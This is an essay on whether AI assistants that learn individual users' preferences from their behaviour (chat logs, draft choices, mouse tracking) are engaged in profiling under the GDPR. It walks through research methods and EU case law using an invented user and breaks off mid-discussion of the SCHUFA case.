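# Learning users' preferences from their behaviour: is it profiling, and is it open to the same objections?

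## What is being compared, and why might the two be alike?

Preference learning uses people's choices, ratings or other behaviour to estimate what they want, so that a system can act on the estimate. Chatbots depend on it, as do recommender systems, which pick the next video, song or product to show someone. Profiling is an older practice with a worse reputation. In profiling, lenders, insurers and advertisers gather data about a person, use automated methods to work out what that person is like or will probably do, and treat the person accordingly. European data protection law restricts profiling. A chatbot that searches a user's past messages to learn what sort of answer she likes seems, at first sight, to be doing much the same thing. If it is, the objections to profiling may apply to it too.

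### What a behavioural log holds

Preference learning starts from a behavioural log, a stored record of what a user did with a service. In a recommender, the log consists mostly of small actions, such as leaving a film after ten minutes, skipping a song, or lingering over a pair of boots without buying them. A chatbot's log is richer because people write to chatbots in sentences. It holds their messages, corrections, edits to drafts, and choices when the system shows two answers side by side. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, separates explicit feedback (ratings, corrections, stated preferences) from implicit feedback (engagement, editing behaviour, the flow of a conversation). Unlike explicit feedback, implicit feedback doesn't have to be deliberate.

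ChatGPT shows how a commercial assistant can move from one towards the other. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's 2026 announcement of a new memory system, says that the first version, from April 2024, relied on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember a trip to Singapore. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that reads across past chats and writes its own notes without a request from the user. The 2026 version is based on that process. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a user asks for help with a trip, and the assistant plans around a taste for wildlife photography, a need for strong air conditioning and a dislike of cramped seating when dining alone. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory can also draw on a user's files and on connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region.

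An invented user, Mara, has spent three months asking an AI assistant about her work, her family and her sleep. Now and then the assistant shows her two drafts of an answer, one gentle and one blunt, and she keeps picking the blunt one. She has never told it what tone she prefers. From this log, a system could draw the modest conclusion that Mara likes direct answers, and act on it. It could also try to draw larger conclusions, such as that she cares more about honesty than comfort, or that trouble at work keeps her awake. These may be wrong, but they require only the data that the company already had to keep for the modest one.

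### Where the idea comes from

Economists were inferring preferences from choices long before chatbots existed. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer demand on purchases themselves. Economists at the time explained purchases by utility, a quantity of satisfaction that shoppers supposedly maximise and that nobody could measure with much certainty. On Samuelson's approach, if a shopper can afford either of two baskets of goods, A or B, and buys A, she reveals a preference for A over B. If her preferences stay the same, she will not buy B on another day when she can still afford A. In symbols, if she buys A at prices *p* and *p*·A ≥ *p*·B, then whenever she buys B at some other prices *q*, A must cost more than she spends (*q*·A > *q*·B). Economists call this the weak axiom of revealed preference, and it lets them test whether a shopper's choices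 are consistent without asking her anything. A revealed preference is one that an observer attributes to someone because of what she chose, whereas a stated preference is one she reports herself.

Mara chooses between two drafts, just as the shopper chooses between two baskets. Developers usually use such choices to train a reward model, which scores possible responses by how well they match learned preferences. They then train the chatbot to produce responses that score well.

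### Why align a model to one person

Most preference learning pools its data. A developer collects comparisons from many people, trains one reward model on all of them, and releases one chatbot to everybody. The reward model therefore reveals little about any one person, such as Mara. *IceBreaker for Conversational Agents* (2026), a paper on suggesting opening messages to chatbot users, reviews earlier work and finds the same pattern in recommendation and search. Methods trained on clicks and comparative judgments fit a model to the preferences of a platform's users overall, not to those of each user.

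Personalised alignment instead adjusts a model's behaviour to the preferences or values of one user. A value is a lasting priority, such as security or independence, that guides a person's choices across many situations. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) describes this as a shift from asking which response is better on average to asking which is better for a specific user. To answer the second question, a system needs a user profile, which is any representation of the user that it holds, whether readable text, a list of numbers or adjusted model weights.

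The reason to learn individual users' preferences is that the average user may not exist. Gârbacea imagines that 60% of annotators, the people whose ratings train the model, prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats. A model trained on their pooled ratings learns to be direct, which suits the other 40% badly. When people differ in several ways at once, the model fully suits even fewer of them. If three independent preferences each split 60 to 40, only about 22% of users are in the majority on all three. Gârbacea also points out that current datasets over-represent English-speaking, Western and educated people.

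Gârbacea supports this with Arrow's impossibility theorem, a 1950 result on voting. It proves that no method of combining several people's rankings into one can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Gârbacea concedes that the theorem does not strictly apply, because reward models average continuous scores instead of combining rankings. It still helps support the narrower point that a developer who pools preferences has made a choice about whose preferences count, even if only by taking an average.

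A simple way to personalise a model would be to sort users into groups and fit the model to each group. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) tested something close to this in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*. From 959 Americans who had completed a 57-item questionnaire on 19 values, they selected 152 with very different priorities. They then had a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, give advice on invented dilemmas. An automated rater scored how strongly each answer expressed the relevant values, and the researchers compared the order of those values with the order in the person's own profile, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The match was 0.13 with no personalisation, and still 0.13 when the model was told the person's age, gender, political affiliation and ethnicity. The best method that used the person's own values reached 0.52.

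Readers may notice less of a difference than those figures suggest. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh asked people to rate answers from a simpler version of the method, the targeted values scored only 0.19 points higher on a six-point scale. The finding that group labels barely helped matters more here, because it gives designers a reason to learn about the individual. Poole and Jahanbakhsh did that with a questionnaire, but few people will answer 57 questions before asking for advice, and the log of their past interactions already exists. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists several methods that learn a user's preferences from such interactions instead.

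### Profiling before AI assistants

Credit scoring is the classic example of profiling. A lender finds which facts about many past borrowers were associated with missed payments, and uses those facts to score each new applicant. Targeted advertising works similarly, but predicts purchases instead of missed payments. The *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), from the Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, describe less familiar cases. Some insurers set their rates by how a customer drives, using sensors that detect hard braking and fast acceleration. A phone app that uses location data to find restaurant discounts may also work out from it that the user gets home late, and show him adverts for pizza delivery. Worse, a data broker may sort people into categories such as "Tough Start: Young Single Parents" and sell the lists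 to companies that offer payday loans.

The Working Party, following the Council of Europe, describes profiling in three stages: collecting data, analysing it automatically for correlations, and applying those correlations to an individual. Personalised alignment can follow the same stages. The company stores Mara's log, training finds a pattern (perhaps that people who pick blunt drafts also tend to like short answers), and the assistant gives Mara short answers. This similarity is the main reason to suspect that the two practices are alike, and it holds whatever anyone's motives are.

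The vocabulary overlaps too. Poole and Jahanbakhsh call the part of their system that derives a user's values its "profiling component", but in the same paper they warn that fitting a model to a whole group risks "algorithmic profiling". In that warning they seem to mean stereotyping, or treating everyone in a group as the same. In that sense, learning about Mara as an individual is a remedy for profiling. The legal definition of profiling is broader and explicitly mentions personal preferences and interests.

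That law is the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, in full *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It has applied since May 2018, and it reaches companies outside the EU if they offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Four of its terms come up constantly:

- The data subject is the person whom the data are about. Here that is Mara, who we can suppose lives in the EU.
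- The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, which in her case would normally be the company that runs the assistant.
- A legal basis is one of six grounds without which a controller may not process personal data at all. They are consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and the controller's or a third party's legitimate interests, so long as the person's own interests and rights do not outweigh them.
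- Special category data reveal traits that Article 9 of the GDPR specially protects, among them health, ethnic origin, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions and sexual orientation. Article 9 prohibits processing them unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

The Working Party reads the regulation as allowing a controller to profile people if it has a legal basis and follows the general principles, which include fairness, transparency and collecting no more data than it needs. Article 22, headed *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, sets a stricter rule for decisions made by a machine alone. It gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions where the effects are legal or similarly significant, with some exceptions. The standard example is an online loan application that an algorithm rejects with no human involved.

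### Three objections and a reply

One objection to profiling is that it exposes sensitive traits. People who keep a fact about themselves private may reveal it through other facts they had no reason to hide. The Working Party gives the example of food shopping records, which may indicate someone's health. Gârbacea favours personalisation but accepts that it carries the same risk, warning that systems can predict political views, health conditions and sexual orientation from preferences as innocent as liking one style of communication. Mara's questions about sleep are a more direct clue than a preference of that kind.

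The second objection concerns consent. Profiling creates inferred data, which is information about a person that she never supplied and that someone worked out from other data. She often can't see this happening. The Working Party expects a controller that relies on consent to show that people understand exactly what they are agreeing to, which is hard when the controller may not know in advance what it will infer. Mara agreed to use an assistant, but it is much less clear that, by picking one draft over another, she agreed to let a company draw conclusions about her character.

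The third is that the person cannot contest the result, because you can only dispute a conclusion if you know that somebody has reached it. An applicant whom a bank turns down learns of the refusal and can ask for reasons, whereas Mara just gets a slightly blunter answer than she would have had otherwise and has little reason to ask why. Companies do offer some recourse, such as ChatGPT's memory summary, which users can read and correct, but OpenAI describes the summary as a high-level view that may leave details out.

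The question is hard because there is a reply to all three objections. An advertiser builds a profile of Mara to sell her things, and a lender builds one to protect its own money, but designers of personalised alignment intend the profile to serve Mara. OpenAI sums up the purpose of ChatGPT's memory as "knowing you, helping you, and doing more for you". If a friend noticed that Mara likes blunt advice and gave it to her, few people would call it profiling or think the friend should have asked permission first. Perhaps people object to profiling because it uses what is known about them for somebody else's benefit. If so, the objections lose much of their force when the profile helps the person it describes.

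Profilers have made a similar claim, however. The Working Party's list of the benefits of profiling includes tailoring products and services to individual needs. The designer's intentions also do not limit what someone else could do with the profile. Poole and Jahanbakhsh expect responses that match a person's values to be more persuasive to that person, and they see no way to remove this danger by changing the method, because personalisation itself makes the responses more persuasive. A note that Mara trusts blunt talk, sleeps badly and worries about her job would help an assistant advise her well and would be just as useful to a company selling sleeping pills.

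## How does a system turn behaviour into a model of a person?

An assistant that adapts to Mara must record a signal from her behaviour, infer something about her from it, store the result, and use it when writing its next answer to her. Companies publish little about how their products do this, but researchers publish a good deal about their own systems, which differ most in how they make inferences and what they store.

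### The signal

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is the clearest signal, but only 1–3% of users give one, according to an estimate cited in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026). Search engines dealt with a similar shortage by learning from clicks, but a chatbot's answer usually contains few links. Chang and colleagues therefore studied how people move their hands and eyes as they read.

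The researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and asked them to question chatbots about topics they had heard of but didn't know well. In about half of the tasks, a worker saw two answers side by side and said which was better. With the workers' consent, the website logged the mouse's position about ten times a second and used the webcam to estimate where on the page they were looking. The resulting dataset, IFLLM, covers 1,336 conversations with 59 workers.

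Models given only the question and the two answers correctly predicted which answer a worker preferred about 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A predictor that also used mouse and gaze data reached 64%. Its most useful clues were that people tend to spend longer on an answer they like and to read more of it. Mouse data, which any website can record without a webcam, mattered more than gaze data. Accuracy fell to 61% without mouse data, but only to 63% without gaze data. Chang and colleagues think this is because readers have to move the mouse over a long answer to scroll through it.

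A predictor that is wrong about a third of the time doesn't reveal much about any single choice by a reader, but its predictions can still be useful in bulk. Chang and colleagues used them to train eight small language models, and an AI judge scored the models' answers out of ten. Training on predictions from the text alone raised the score by 0.12 points, and training on predictions that included mouse data but not eye data raised it by 0.35. The workers' own stated choices raised it by only 0.11. Chang and colleagues think this is because the stated choices, unlike the predictions, came with no measure of confidence. They also warn that their results may encourage companies to track mouse movements without asking.

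### From choices to a probability

Suppose the assistant ignores Mara's mouse and uses only her choices between drafts. The standard way to learn from such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a reward, *r*, and makes the probability that a user prefers response A to response B depend on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

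The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being chosen. If A's reward is one point higher, A's chance is 73%, and if it is three points higher, A's chance is 95%. To train a reward model, a developer adjusts the rewards to make the choices in the data as probable as possible.

There is no person in this formula, so when users disagree it can only average them. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, dealt with this by adding a user variable, *z*, so that the reward depends on who is reading:

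P(A preferred to B, given *z*) = σ(*r*(A, *z*) − *r*(B, *z*))

Here *z* stands for whatever about a user shifts her choices. Nobody can observe it, so the system has to infer it from those choices.

In a very simple version, *z* has two possible values. Say that users of the blunt type pick the blunt draft 80% of the time, while users of the gentle type pick it 40% of the time. (In the formula, the blunt draft's reward is 1.39 points higher for the blunt type and 0.41 points lower for the gentle type.) The assistant knows nothing about Mara at first, and treats the two types as equally likely. She then picks the blunt draft three times in a row. A user of the blunt type would do that with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, and a user of the gentle type with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Mara belongs to the blunt type is now

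0.512 / (0.512 + 0.064) ≈ 89%

Her three choices took the estimate from 50% to 67%, then 80%, then 89%. If she picked a gentle draft next, it would drop to 73%.

The 89% is the probability that Mara is the blunt type, not the probability that she will pick the blunt draft next. The assistant should put the second probability at about 76%, because even users of the blunt type sometimes want a gentle answer. This is a moderate improvement on the 60% it would have predicted before her three choices. A reward model for the average user would keep predicting 60% however many blunt drafts she chose.

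The estimate also depends on other people. If only one user in ten were of the blunt type, the same three choices would put the probability that Mara is blunt at 47%, and the assistant should still lean slightly towards thinking her gentle. Designers have little choice but to rely on other users' data. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* that one person's interactions are often too few to learn from alone, and that it helps to use the preferences some users share. So a system that treats Mara as an individual may still be judging her partly by what people like her have done, much as a lender does.

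The calculation assumes that there are only two types and that Mara's choices are consistent. Real people fit these assumptions less well. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, review evidence that people choose less consistently when they have no strong view or when the two options hardly differ. If Mara was half asleep for two of her three choices, the assistant has less evidence than the calculation implies. The calculation also can't explain why she chose as she did. She may have picked the blunt drafts because they were shorter and she was in a hurry.

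Poddar and colleagues replaced the two types with a list of numbers, *z*. A neural network reads a few of a user's choices and produces a range of likely values for *z*. A second network then scores responses for a user with that *z*. Training rewards both networks for predicting the user's choices and penalises estimates that stray from a common starting point, so the estimate for a user with little history stays close to it. The method needs to know only which choices came from the same person, not Mara's age, job or nationality. It can also work out which pair of drafts would reveal most about her and show her those. Newer systems have overtaken it, and many of them make their inferences in words.

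### Inference in words

A large language model can skip *z* and describe the user in words. Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, tested how well models do this from a single comparison. They gave a model a question and two answers, told it which answer someone preferred, and asked for a one-sentence description of that person. One question was whether brownies would be all right for a school cake drive. The model suggested that a person who preferred a plain yes "values simplicity", and that one who preferred the answer with packaging advice is practical and likes logistics.

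The best open model, Llama 3.1 405B, got 91% of its descriptions right, meaning that another model, GPT-4o, could read the description and pick the answer it was supposed to explain. This tests only whether a description fits a choice, because there was no actual person to compare it with. The model did almost as well when it had to explain a preference for the answer that most people had rejected. Balepur and colleagues welcome this because it helps developers serve people with unusual tastes. They also trained a smaller model on the descriptions, and ten students who wrote their own descriptions found that it tailored its answers to them better than an ordinary model did.

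But the same result is a reason for caution about Mara. A system that can generate a plausible reason for either choice will generate one for whichever she makes. From one blunt draft, it might equally infer that she values honesty over comfort, that she is busy, or that she reads on a small screen.

The obvious remedy is to test the guess against more of what she has done. *PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that does this to learn how a person likes to write. The assistant first writes, say, an email, using what it has already inferred about the user. It compares its email with the one the user wrote, revises its description of the user's preferences to account for the differences, and tries again, up to three times. It then splits the description into separate parts, such as "use emojis", and scores each part against the user's other writing, from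 −2 (strong contradiction) to +2 (strong confirmation). It drops any part with a low average score, but only after checking at least two pieces of writing.

PREDICT scored about 73 on a scale where 0 is writing with no knowledge of the user's preferences and 100 is writing with the true list of them. CIPHER, an earlier method that learns from the edits people make to an assistant's drafts, scored about 32. In both cases GPT-4o played the users, following a hidden list of preferences. This makes it possible to check inferences against the true preferences, but the simulated users are unusually consistent. Even with these users, the descriptions could miss the underlying preference. When a simulated user wrote summaries in the style of a tweet, PREDICT tended to note hashtags, emojis and catchy phrases without recognising that the user was writing a tweet. Such a description can predict quite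 well what someone will write next and still be a poor account of what she wants.

Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) reported a revised method, PROSE, in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*. It improved on CIPHER by 33%, with GPT-4o again simulating the users.

### How much can behaviour reveal?

A handful of simulated writers can't show whether any of this works across a large population. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) attempt a much larger scale in *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User* with AlignX, a dataset of 1,311,622 examples, most of them from the discussion site Reddit. Each example pairs a post and two replies with some evidence about a user, and the task is to work out which reply that user would prefer. Li and colleagues describe preferences along 90 dimensions, drawn from psychological theories of personality and need, earlier alignment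 research, and interest tags on social media. On each dimension a user can want more, want less or have no clear preference. One of their illustrations is a young executive who is low in agreeableness, likes direct communication and dislikes emotions. A system could reach a similar description of Mara from her blunt drafts with only a small inference.

Each of the million users in the title is a composite of strangers who seem to agree. Li and colleagues discarded the usernames to protect privacy, so they could not tell which comments came from the same person. They built each AlignX user's history by searching the data for 16 comments, or 16 pairs of replies, that indicated the preference in question.

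Li and colleagues trained two versions of a model on the full dataset. One version reads the evidence about a user directly in its prompt. The other first infers a list of preferences from the evidence, then uses the list to answer. When the evidence was behaviour, both versions identified the preferred reply 58% to 60% of the time. Ordinary chat models of similar size stayed close to 50%, as did Poddar and colleagues' method in the only comparison that Li and colleagues could run on this test. Accuracy rose to as much as 91% when the evidence was a written description of the user. It also reached 91% when the researchers gave the second version the correct list of preferences instead of having it infer one. Li and colleagues conclude that working out what someone prefers is harder than acting on it.

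That seems right in general, but the 91% overstates how well written descriptions work. A language model wrote each description after comparing the same two replies that the trained model later had to choose between, so the description more or less contained the answer. Few people's descriptions of themselves would do that. The 58–60% is harder to interpret. Composite users are consistent by construction, which should make them easier to predict than Mara. On the other hand, Mara's log covers three months rather than 16 comments, and she is writing to a machine about her own life.

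### Four ways of keeping the result, and one that keeps no one in particular

A system can store its estimate of Mara's preferences as text, as a user vector, or as model weights specific to her, or it can store nothing and infer them again each time. The choice greatly affects what she or anyone else could later do with the estimate. A reward model that learns from everybody's logs at once is different from all four.

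| What the system holds | Could Mara read it? | Could a different model use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Text about her, such as notes or a summary | Yes, if the company shows it to her | Yes |
| A user vector | No | Not without further training |
| Weights of her own | No | Generally not |
| Nothing after the conversation ends | There is nothing to read | There is nothing to pass on |
| One reward model for everybody | It has no entry for her | Yes, as a scorer for all users |

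ChatGPT's memory notes are text. The scores that Poole and Jahanbakhsh took from questionnaires are in effect text too, because each number comes with the name of a value. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for text. Its system, AlignXplore+, reads a user's history and writes a summary of her preferences. When new interactions arrive, it combines them with the old summary to write a new one, so it never has to reread the whole history.

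AlignXplore+ learns to write these summaries by trial and error. A second model uses each summary to predict the user's next choice, and the reward rises with the probability that model assigns to what the user actually chose. A first summary also earns reward if it is a good basis for later updates. This is an effective way to get summaries that predict well, but the reward has no term for leaving things out. If a remark about Mara's insomnia helped to predict her choices, the training would favour including it.

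On nine tests of recommendation and conversation, a small model averaged 75.1% with summaries from AlignXplore+, 72.1% with summaries from the model Liu and colleagues built it on, and 73.6% with summaries from DeepSeek-R1, which is more than 80 times larger. The AlignXplore+ summaries also worked with two other models. Across the groups of tests, they beat the best summaries from systems of similar size by 1 to 9 percentage points.

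Predictions were less reliable when they carried over from one activity to another. Summaries of how people judged replies to posts predicted their choice of news stories 75% of the time, but summaries of their news clicks predicted their choice of replies only 51% of the time, hardly better than guessing. News clicks seem to reveal little about how a person likes to be spoken to, though Liu and colleagues had to construct these cross-domain users by combining separate datasets.

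Text also loses detail. A recommender that Liu and colleagues trained to read the raw history directly was right about films 98% of the time, compared with 76% for the summaries. But people can read text, and so can any model. Liu and colleagues say that being able to read the summaries gives users control over "their digital profiles". Because any model can read them too, a company Mara has never dealt with could understand a summary of her just as easily. In their ethics statement, Liu and colleagues say that they did not use their data for "profiling or decision-making about individuals". That is a fair description of research on anonymous records, but a company running the same system on its customers could hardly say the same.

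A user vector is compact, and its numbers have meaning only within the model trained to interpret them. This kept Mara from checking it, but it also makes the vector much harder to misuse outside the system that produced it. Poddar and colleagues' *z* is one example. Another common design learns a vector for each user's account number while training the reward model. Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on three datasets and found this design the most accurate, by up to 6% over a separate reward model for each user. They attribute the advantage to what the shared part of the model learns from other users.

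With per-user weights, the system trains a model for Mara, or a small add-on called an adapter, which takes less computation and changes how a shared model behaves when she uses it. There is no separate description of her. Dong and colleagues found that separate reward models were especially good for people with unusual tastes. In one dataset, a simulated user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A reward model trained for that user captured those preferences, while the user vector captured them only in part. But after reward models were adapted to individuals, their scores on tests of safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%, a loss that Dong and colleagues call the personalisation tax. The size of the loss depended on how much users disagreed. On a dataset of summaries where people mostly wanted the same thing, personalising had little benefit and did little harm.

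The last option is to store nothing about Mara and let the assistant infer her preferences during the conversation. If she writes "just tell me" in her second message, a capable model will be more direct in its next reply. It has inferred something about her, but the inference exists only while the model is processing the conversation. A halfway version looks up some of Mara's earlier choices whenever she asks a question and puts them in the prompt. This system stores no profile, but it keeps the log, so it can repeat the inference at any time.

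In Dong and colleagues' comparison, this halfway version came last and did little better than guessing. They blame the model, Llama 2 7B, which was small and is now very old. GPT-4o did far better in the PREDICT experiments. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues showed it examples of a user's past writing, with no description of the user, it matched PREDICT on emails and beat it on summaries. Using the examples and a written description together worked best. Written descriptions were also easier for people to work with and about ten times shorter. Still, a company with a strong model and a good log can get much of the benefit of a profile without keeping one.

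A shared reward model, by contrast, need not model any individual. Chang and colleagues tried to personalise their predictor by including the identities of the five most active workers, but this did not help, so they left identity out. The finished predictor captures general patterns, such as that people read further into answers they like. It contains no estimate of any one worker's tastes, and the chatbots trained with it don't treat one user differently from another. If Mara's behaviour went into such a system, it would slightly change the answers that everybody gets.

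The process is still not anonymous from start to finish. Somebody has to record Mara's mouse movements before the predictor can use them, and each label the predictor gives one of her choices is a conclusion about her, however trivial. That conclusion goes into a pool, whereas in the other four arrangements the system applies it to her, even where it is discarded a few minutes later.

### Using it

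How the assistant uses its estimate of Mara depends on how the system has stored it. Text such as "prefers direct answers" goes into the prompt along with Mara's question. An adapter changes the assistant's calculations. A user vector can feed a reward model, which may score several finished drafts so that the assistant can send the best one, or may guide the choice of words as the assistant writes. Xie and colleagues note that guiding word choice this way allows fine control but takes a lot of computing, and that the reward models behind it are not very transparent. Prompts take less computing but can hold only a limited amount of information about a user.

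Whatever the method, the system logs Mara's reaction to the new answer and uses it as the next signal, which can distort what it learns. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found that when users edit an assistant's draft, the draft influences what they write, and the researchers designed their tests so that user and assistant wrote separately. An assistant that has classified Mara as the blunt type has a similar effect on her log. If it stops showing her gentle drafts, she can't choose one, so the log would contain little evidence of it if she came to prefer them.

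The assistant could adapt Poddar and colleagues' technique of picking the most informative pair, and continue to offer Mara a gentle draft now and then to see what she does. This would keep the estimate open to correction, but the assistant would be showing her some drafts in order to study her, and she would have no way of knowing which.

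## Does preference learning meet the legal definition of profiling?

Learning the preferences of one particular user almost always meets the GDPR's definition of profiling. Article 4(4) defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person", and its examples of such aspects include "personal preferences", "interests" and "behaviour". An assistant that works out from a user's choices that she likes blunt answers is analysing her behaviour to predict a preference. Thomas Helbing's *Profiling (Article 4(4) GDPR)*, a legal commentary, illustrates this part of the definition with a recommendation algorithm that uses clicks.

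It is less clear whether the definition covers systems that pool everybody's behaviour, discard their inferences, or hold data that only some companies can link to Mara. The Article 29 Working Party breaks the definition into three requirements that help with these cases: the processing must be automated, the data must be personal, and the objective must be to evaluate someone.

### Automated evaluation

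The automation requirement is easy to meet because the definition covers "any form" of automated processing. A company doesn't necessarily escape the definition by having employees check the results.

Evaluation is harder to define. The Working Party takes it to mean an assessment or judgement about a person. A business that sorts its customers by age to get an overview of them isn't profiling, because it draws no conclusion about any individual. Fining a driver purely on the evidence of a speed camera isn't profiling either, but the fine becomes a decision based on profiling if its size also depends on how the driver has behaved over time.

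Personalised alignment can count as profiling even if its purpose is to write better answers, not to evaluate users. A lender evaluates borrowers as a means of getting its money back, and credit scoring is clearly profiling. The definition also has no exception for trivial preferences, wrong guesses or profiles that benefit the person they describe.

### Personal data, but for whom?

Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A log that the company keeps under Mara's account clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether the log still qualifies if the company replaces her name with a code and sends it to a contractor that trains its models.

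The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), considered a similar arrangement in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, intervened in the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017 and later invited its former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. The SRB passed 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names (Chiara, 2025, *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*). Only the SRB could match the codes to people. Some commenters complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte.

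According to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the comments related to the people who wrote them because they expressed personal opinions, so the regulator did not also have to examine the comments' purpose or effects. Mara's choice of one draft over another expresses a personal opinion, so it presumably relates to her even before anyone infers anything from it.

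The CJEU also held that coded data are not always personal data for everyone. If the coding prevents a recipient from identifying anybody, the data may not be personal for that recipient. They remain personal for an organisation that can reverse the coding, and that organisation must tell people who the recipients of their data will be, whether or not those recipients can identify them. Mara's log therefore remains personal data for the company that runs her assistant, even if the company codes it, as long as it keeps the key.

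Chiara suggests that a recipient like its contractor could in theory reuse such data to train algorithms without triggering the GDPR, provided the controller had told people that this might happen. The recipient must also have no realistic way of identifying anyone, and must not pass the data to somebody who does. A bare list of which drafts users picked might meet those conditions, but three months of Mara's messages about her job and family probably would not, because her own words could identify her.

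In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a version of this approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data. White reported in October 2026, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the member states had decided to keep the existing definition and that the European Parliament had not yet settled its position. For now, the definition stands as the Court has interpreted it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national regulators and replaced the Working Party in 2018. Its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) likewise accept that the same data can be anonymous for one organisation but not for another.

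### The four ways of storing a profile

A written note that Mara prefers direct answers is the clearest case of profiling. But if she asks the assistant to remember that she is vegetarian, and it stores exactly that, it has recorded a statement without evaluating her. The Working Party similarly says that sorting people by known characteristics is not necessarily profiling. ChatGPT's first memory system mostly stored what users asked it to remember, whereas the background process that OpenAI added later is much closer to profiling.

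It makes no legal difference that nobody can read a user vector. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. The company is profiling Mara, because it stores her vector under her account and uses it only to predict what she will like.

In the same opinion, the EDPB considers that a model tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate that voice cannot be anonymous. The comparison with per-user weights isn't exact, because an adapter for Mara is meant to please her and need not reproduce anything she wrote. Still, the company made it from her data, can link it to her, and switches it on because it reflects her preferences. All three requirements seem to be met.

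A system can also profile someone without storing a profile of them, because the GDPR treats profiling as a kind of processing, and processing includes retrieving, consulting and using data. A system that looks up Mara's earlier choices whenever she asks a question is profiling her each time, much like the authority that sets a fine from a driver's record.

Inference within one conversation is a less clear case of profiling. An assistant that gets to the point because Mara writes "just tell me" has followed an instruction. But if it concludes from the tone of six messages that she is tired and impatient, and shortens its answers, it has evaluated her. Read literally, the definition covers this, even though people do it to one another all day. If the company doesn't keep the log, the conclusion disappears with the conversation, so much less is at stake in practice.

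### A reward model trained on everybody

The answer is least clear for a single reward model that is trained on all users' logs and has no entry for Mara. The finished model, its training and its use are easier to assess separately.

The Irish regulator asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. The EDPB answered that it may not, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in the model's parameters, and that regulators must judge each case individually. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of extracting personal data about people in the training set, or obtaining such data by querying the model, by any means reasonably likely to be used.

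A reward model outputs a score, so it has fewer ways to reveal Mara's personal information than a chatbot that might repeat her words. But the EDPB also mentions membership inference, which means working out whether a particular person's data were in the training set. An unusual comparison made by Mara could leave a detectable trace in the model. Showing that the model contains no file under her name isn't enough, because the developer has to produce evidence that such a trace is unlikely.

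Even if the finished model is anonymous, its training used personal data. Whether that training was also profiling depends on what the developer did with the data. If Mara picked draft B and the developer used her pick to adjust a reward model shared by all users, no one drew any further conclusion about her. The developer then resembles the business that sorts its customers by age to get an overview.

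The mouse-tracking system that Chang and colleagues built is different, because it first predicts which answer a particular reader preferred. That step fits the wording of Article 4(4), since it uses personal data to predict one person's preference. A company could reply that its purpose was statistical, and the Working Party does give weight to purpose. But the business in the Working Party's example makes no predictions about individuals, whereas this system makes one for every pair of answers. The system probably profiles people briefly during training, but the model it produces probably does not.

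When the finished model scores drafts for Mara, it processes her question, which is personal data. The EDPB notes that the GDPR applies to personal data that a company handles while using a model, even if the model is anonymous. But the score reflects how well people in general would like that answer to that question. In the notation used for reward models, *r*(A) evaluates an answer, while *r*(A, *z*) evaluates an answer for a particular person and so depends on an evaluation of that person. A shared model can also produce scores specific to Mara if the company includes its notes about her in the model's input, because the notes then have the same function as *z*.

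### Article 22 is a separate question

Most profiling falls outside Article 22, although people often discuss the two as if they were the same thing. Article 22 covers only decisions made entirely by automated means, so it does not apply when a company builds a profile but decides nothing with it, or when a bank employee uses a profile to help decide on a mortgage.

The leading case on this is usually known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase the data she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her a score and a broad outline of its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

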